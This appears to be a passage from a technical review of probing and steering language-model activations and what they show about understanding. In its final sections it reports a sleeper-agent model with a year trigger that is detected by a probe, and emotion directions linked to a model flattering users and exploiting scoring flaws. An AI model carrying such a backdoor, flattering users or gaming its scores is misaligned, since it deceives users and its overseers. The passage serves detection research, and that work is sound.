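| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.095 |
| Difference of means | 0.948 | 0.297 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.633 |
| Prompting | 0.910 | 0.698 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | |

The probe and the difference of means detect concepts about equally well, but the difference of means steers three times as well by this score. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction for both tasks and does well at both, so the same direction can detect a concept well and steer well. Asking for the concept in the prompt still steers best. Word counts come within about 0.03 of the probe at detection, so most of what the probe detects is visible in the text's vocabulary.

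The earlier six-text example suggests why a probe's weights can steer badly. The difference of means there was (3, 0). Adding it to the negative text at (2, 1) gives (5, 1), the position of one of the positive texts. The corrected direction subtracts the second number from the first. Moving the same negative text equally far along that direction gives about (4.1, −1.1), and no text in the example has a negative second number. The correction is useful for reading, but using it to edit produces an activation unlike any that the later layers may have received.

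Khan and colleagues also found that directions that work equally well for reading emotion can differ greatly in how well they steer the model. They made a second version of their emotion directions by removing the main pattern of variation in neutral texts. For the 0.5B model, probes on the two versions classified tweets almost equally well, at 88.7 and 88.0 percent. They then combined each version into one direction from negative to positive emotion and added it at 5 percent of the activation's length. The original version shifted the model's preference between "positive" and "negative" by 0.11, and the cleaned version shifted it by 0.39. The strongest of 50 random directions shifted it by 0.19.

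### Backup pathways and oversized edits

If removing a property from the activations has little effect on the model's output, the model may still use that property, because other parts of the model can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was disabled, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for single attention heads in models from several families, including the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. It compared how much a head adds directly to the score of the correct next token with how much that score falls when the head's output is replaced by its output on unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The compensation was incomplete and varied a lot from token to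 token.

A removed property can also reappear in later layers. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers above recovered most of it, losing only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The deletion removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. An experiment that removes sentiment at a middle layer should therefore include new probes trained on later layers. If sentiment can be read there again, an unchanged answer is weak evidence about whether the model needs it.

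Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a model can compensate for a removed component without a backup switching on. They studied true/false judgments in four instruction-tuned models of the next size up. In each, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the correct verdict. Many later components already counteracted those neurons in the unmodified model. Weakening the neurons also weakened this counteraction, so the verdict changed less than expected. Of the 81 later components tested, 52 behaved this way and 16 reinforced the signal. Whichever account is right, removal can understate how much a model relies on what was removed.

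Edits can also exaggerate how much the model depends on a direction. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made replies follow the instruction less well. Removing a direction can also be too strong an edit, because zero is not a neutral value. Suppose, for illustration, that the component along a sentiment direction is about 5 for positive texts and 3 for negative ones. Full removal sets it to 0 for both, well below even the negative texts. The model might then label nearly everything negative and lose accuracy, even if other directions still allowed it to rank the texts correctly by sentiment.

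Setting the component to the midpoint, 4, would remove the difference between the classes without moving either of them far. With $m$ as the midpoint between the two class averages, the formula becomes

$$h' = h - QQ^\top(h - m).$$

Reporting AUROC alongside accuracy would also help, as it does for oracles that are biased towards one answer. For tense, a researcher could swap the tense component of the activations between "They walked home" and "They walk home" at the same token, then check whether the model continues the story in the other tense. The swapped values stay within the range that ordinary text produces.

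## What recovery can and cannot show about understanding

Suppose a probe reads the past tense of "They walked home" from the middle layers of a small model, and the swap proposed above changes the tense in which the model continues the story. That would be about as good a result as one can get for a simple property. Concluding from it that the model understands the sentence takes several steps, some much better supported than others.

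### The argument in premises

1. A probe predicts the label of new texts from the model's activations.
2. If a probe can do this, the model's own processing has made the property available.
3. If the model's processing has made the property available, the model represents it.
4. If the model represents the property, it understands the property.
5. If the model understands a property of a text, it understands the text.

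Therefore, the model understands the text.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim. It holds for sentiment and verb endings in small instruction-tuned models. For names and gender, the best results come from base models or larger models.

Premise 5 is false as it stands. Any English speaker can tell that "The wug blicked the dax" is in the past tense without knowing what happened. A reader can also recognise a hostile review without following its complaints about the plot. Even a perfect reading of a text's sentiment, named entities, tense and gender would leave out most of what the text says.

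Premise 2 fails whenever the probe could have done as well without the model's training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard statistics, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reports something similar for sentiment in BERT. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reset copies of the model, so beating chance was no evidence that BERT had worked out the sentiment. The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers, and it might have been significant in a larger test.

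### When a model represents a property

The strength of premise 3 depends on what "represents" means. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses theories on which a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. On such a theory, premise 3 is easy to accept, because a successful probe is direct evidence of representation. But premise 4 is then false, because a printed review carries at least as much information about its own sentiment as any activation computed from it, and the page does not understand the review.

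Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. A successful probe is enough to establish only the first criterion, and testing the other two requires editing the activations.

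Let $g$ be a probe that returns a probability for each label, $h$ the activation and $a(h)$ the edited activation. To test for use, the edit must make the probe less certain:

$$H\bigl(g(a(h))\bigr) > H\bigl(g(h)\bigr),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probe's probabilities. This has to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way later layers read the activation. Meanwhile, probes for other properties should give nearly the same probabilities as before. If the model's output then gets worse, the model was using the information. To test for error, the edit instead moves the probes towards the correct label. If the output improves, the activation had misrepresented the property.

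A test for gender could work as follows. Suppose a model is given "The nurse finished his shift" and continues with "Then she went home", and probes at "shift" predict "female". The researcher moves the activation towards "male" without changing the probes' readings of occupation, tense and number. If the model now writes "he", the activation had misrepresented the nurse's gender, and by Harding's criteria this is good evidence that the model represents gender. If it still writes "she", the mistake may have arisen elsewhere, or the probes may have found a direction that the model doesn't use. None of the gender studies described earlier ran this test.

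This test would be hard to run because occupation and gender go together in ordinary text, so an edit to one may change the other. Harding accepts that in some such cases there may be no fact about which of two properties an activation represents, and treats representation as a matter of degree. One could make the edit by copying the activation from "The nurse finished her shift" into a sentence about a man, or the reverse, but Harding points out that a copied activation counts as a correction only if the model represented the source sentence correctly.

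*Representation in large language models* (2025) denies that a representation must be capable of being wrong. It also objects that Harding's task-relative definition makes explanations less general, since the same activations could represent gender when the model chooses a pronoun but not when it counts words. This second objection is fair. In practice, though, errors are especially useful to researchers because they are the cases where the model's state and the text's label differ.

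### Grades of understanding

Premise 4 requires an account of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects connect. They distinguish three grades of understanding by the mechanism inside the model. Conceptual understanding requires an internal feature that brings together many descriptions of the same thing. Understanding the state of the world requires links between such features that record facts and track changes. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that replaces a list of memorised facts with a rule.

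Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the first grade of understanding is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in images and in phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", and its strongest responses were all to that bridge. When Templeton and colleagues set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz concede that a feature could track the bridge without being about it, since any good predictor of text will develop internal variables that correlate with things in the world. So they also ask whether the feature affects the model's behaviour and helps explain the model's success.

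The oracle question "Does this text mention London?" doesn't test for any of this, because a text search can answer it. A better test would be to train a probe on texts that contain the word "London" and apply it to texts that only describe the city, such as "the British capital" or "la capitale britannique". Texts about Paris and Manchester would show whether the probe responds specifically to London. If the probe passed, and swapping the London component for the Paris one made the model place the events in France, that would be evidence of conceptual understanding.

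Geographical facts would belong to the second grade, and they are readable even in very small models. In *Dead Salmons*, a linear probe on Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It explained about 45 percent of the variation using the embeddings alone, and 38 percent after they passed through randomly reset layers. The probe did only slightly better with trained layers than with random ones, although the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. Much of the readable geography was therefore already in the embeddings, so reading it from a middle layer is weak evidence that the model uses facts about where places are.

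Beckmann and Queloz also stress that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with crude ones in the same model. A model might have a general feature for London and still identify a rare surname by its spelling, so evidence for one name doesn't apply to names in general.

### Form and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that no model trained only on text can learn meaning, whatever its activations look like. They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$ between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Intents concern things outside language, and text alone doesn't contain the link between expressions and those intents.

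"Climbing towards NLU" argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. It illustrates this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to predict one islander's replies to the other. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when one islander describes a catapult for coconuts, it cannot build one, because it has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object. When she asks for help against a bear, it has nothing useful to offer, and more eavesdropping wouldn't change that.

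By Bender and Koller's argument, a probe that labels "contains no wit, only labored gags" as negative has recovered at most a trace of meaning. They allow that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning", but consider it an incomplete reflection of actual meaning. Understanding the review would mean recovering what the critic wanted to convey about an actual film. A test similar to theirs would be to match the review to one of two unlabelled film clips, which a text-only model can't attempt. Bender and Koller acknowledge that their own tests of this kind are unfair, and they use the unfairness to show what is missing from the training data.

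The argument applies less clearly to instruction-tuned models. Bender and Koller exempt systems trained on more than form, and mention dialogues annotated for success as one possible source of grounding. Instruction tuning is at least close to this, since it rewards replies that score better. Their practical prediction also now looks wrong. When they asked GPT-2 for help against a bear, it gave a useless reply, but current chat models give sensible advice. Either the additional training supplied what was missing, or text contains more than they thought.

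Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend the second possibility. They argue that meaning depends on a concept's role among other concepts, not on a link to objects. People understand "postage stamp" through its relations to concepts such as payment, letters and delivery, even though stamps could be made of glass or exist only online. A model can learn such roles from text because human concepts shaped the text, much as one can infer gravity from the motion of the moon. On this account, determining whether a model has meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, because neither its training data nor its architecture can settle the question.

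A single readable label is still weak evidence of understanding. Understanding the past tense includes connecting "The train left" with "The train is no longer here" and ruling out "It leaves in an hour". A probe that separates past from present captures only one of the contrasts involved. Much stronger evidence would come from changing the tense component of the activations from past to future and finding that related outputs change too, including which time words the model predicts and its answer to whether the train is still at the platform.

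Tense may be a favourable case for this theory. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) observes that conceptual roles account for the meanings of logical words better than those of other words. The meaning of "and" plausibly consists in the rules that let us infer "A and B" from A and B together, and either one from "A and B". A name such as "London" refers to something, and its connections with other words may not capture that reference. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role that matters more for some concepts than for others.

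*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Mandelkern and Linzen's different answer for names. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community with a history of using his name. Models trained on that community's texts may inherit the reference. If this is right, "London" in a model's output refers to London because of the word's history, and reading the activations could neither confirm nor refute that it does.

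### The case for probing

Defenders of probing can drop the claim about understanding texts and argue only that the model represents the property. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that a model represents sentiment and $E$ the evidence. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(\neg R\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid R)}{P(E\mid \neg R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)}.$$

A high probe score is evidence that a model represents sentiment to the extent that the score would be surprising if the model didn't. On ordinary reviews, a high score would not be very surprising, because the words alone are often enough for a probe to score well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a high score is 0.95 if the model represents sentiment and 0.90 if it doesn't. A high score then barely raises the odds that the model represents sentiment.

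Tigges and colleagues' experiments on base models provide more evidence. Their sentiment directions agreed across methods, transferred to real reviews and reversed many answers when swapped. These results are expected if the model represents sentiment. Shared vocabulary could explain the transfer, but not why a random direction had almost no effect on the answers. If the combined result has a probability of 0.5 under $R$ and 0.05 otherwise, the odds in favour of $R$ rise tenfold.

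Khan and colleagues cite Reichman and colleagues, who found a common set of emotion directions across contexts and languages, which is hard to attribute to particular words. They also cite Sofroniew and colleagues, who found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affected the model's preferences, its flattery of users and its tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. These results are good reasons to accept premises 2 and 3 for sentiment and emotion in the models tested. Whether they also support premise 4 depends on the account of understanding. Khan and colleagues say that their own emotion directions concern labelled emotional content, not felt emotion.

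### When a reading fails

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed reading that the information isn't there. Barez and colleagues list this among the inappropriate uses of probing. Suppose a reader misses a property in 40 percent of the cases where it is present and correctly finds nothing in 95 percent of the cases where it is absent. By the formula, a failure then lowers the odds that the property is present by a factor of only about 2.4.

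One verbalizer can fail to recover information that another recovers from the same activations. Li and colleagues trained two verbalizers on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one built from the same model and the other from Ministral-8B-Instruct. On layer 15 activations, the first averaged 0.61 across their six factual tasks and the second averaged 0.08. Someone with only the Ministral verbalizer might have concluded that the activations contained almost no information about currencies or athletes.

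Recovery can also fail because of the layer chosen, since some instruments work only over part of the network. The Jacobian lens, for example, translates an activation into words by estimating how it influences later outputs. According to Barez and colleagues, its readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38 and 92 percent depth and are noisy in the early layers. An uninformative reading at 20 percent depth would therefore be weak evidence of what the model represents there.

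Sometimes an activation certainly lacks information about a particular token. In "The nurse finished his shift", the activation at "nurse" cannot reflect the pronoun "his", because the pronoun comes later. To test for absence at later positions, a researcher needs a positive control, such as a copy of the model fine-tuned to carry a known signal at the same layer and token. If the reader detects a weak planted signal in the copy but finds nothing in the original model, that failure is much better evidence of absence.

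### From sentiment to beliefs and goals

Interest in reading activations comes largely from the hope of detecting what a model believes or intends. Success with sentiment or tense is weak evidence that this will work, partly because those labels describe the text, so annotators can read a review and agree that it is negative. They can't tell from a prompt what the model believes, so researchers often label statements as true or false instead. A probe trained on those labels can't distinguish what the model believes from what is true, except on statements where the model is mistaken, and no dataset marks those in advance.

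Beliefs also have a structure that simple properties lack. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy and use correspond roughly to Harding's first two criteria. Coherence means, for example, that a model shouldn't count as fully believing both "The train has left" and "The train has not left". Uniformity means that the same way of reading beliefs should work for trains, chemistry and history. According to the paper, coherence and uniformity have no general counterpart for linguistic properties. The tense of one sentence implies nothing about the tense of the next, so a probe can identify tense perfectly without being tested for coherence.

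A probe that detects empathy in what a model reads may also reveal little about what makes the model's own replies empathetic. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) studied empathy in three models of the next size up. The direction for recognising empathy in a text was nearly at right angles to one computed from the model's own replies, with cosine similarities between 0.13 and 0.20. The paper then removed three directions from each model at all layers. This clearly lowered a judge's score for empathy in only one of the nine cases, and changes in reply length accounted for most of that drop. Probes for deception or hostility could have the same limitation.

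In the most encouraging case, which Barez and colleagues describe, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gives 2024. They computed a direction from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" This direction separated harmful from normal cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

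This is a success on a harder property, but the conditions were favourable. The behaviour had a known trigger, so MacDiarmid and colleagues knew the right answer for every test prompt. They also suggest that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. When a goal emerges in ordinary training, researchers have no such answers to check against, and its traces in the activations may be much fainter.

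Simple properties are still useful for screening out bad verbalizers, because their labels are reliable enough to expose one that answers "no" to everything or changes its answer when someone rephrases the question. There is little reason to trust a verbalizer's account of a model's goals if it can't tell past from present in plain sentences, though this is only the easiest test it has to pass.
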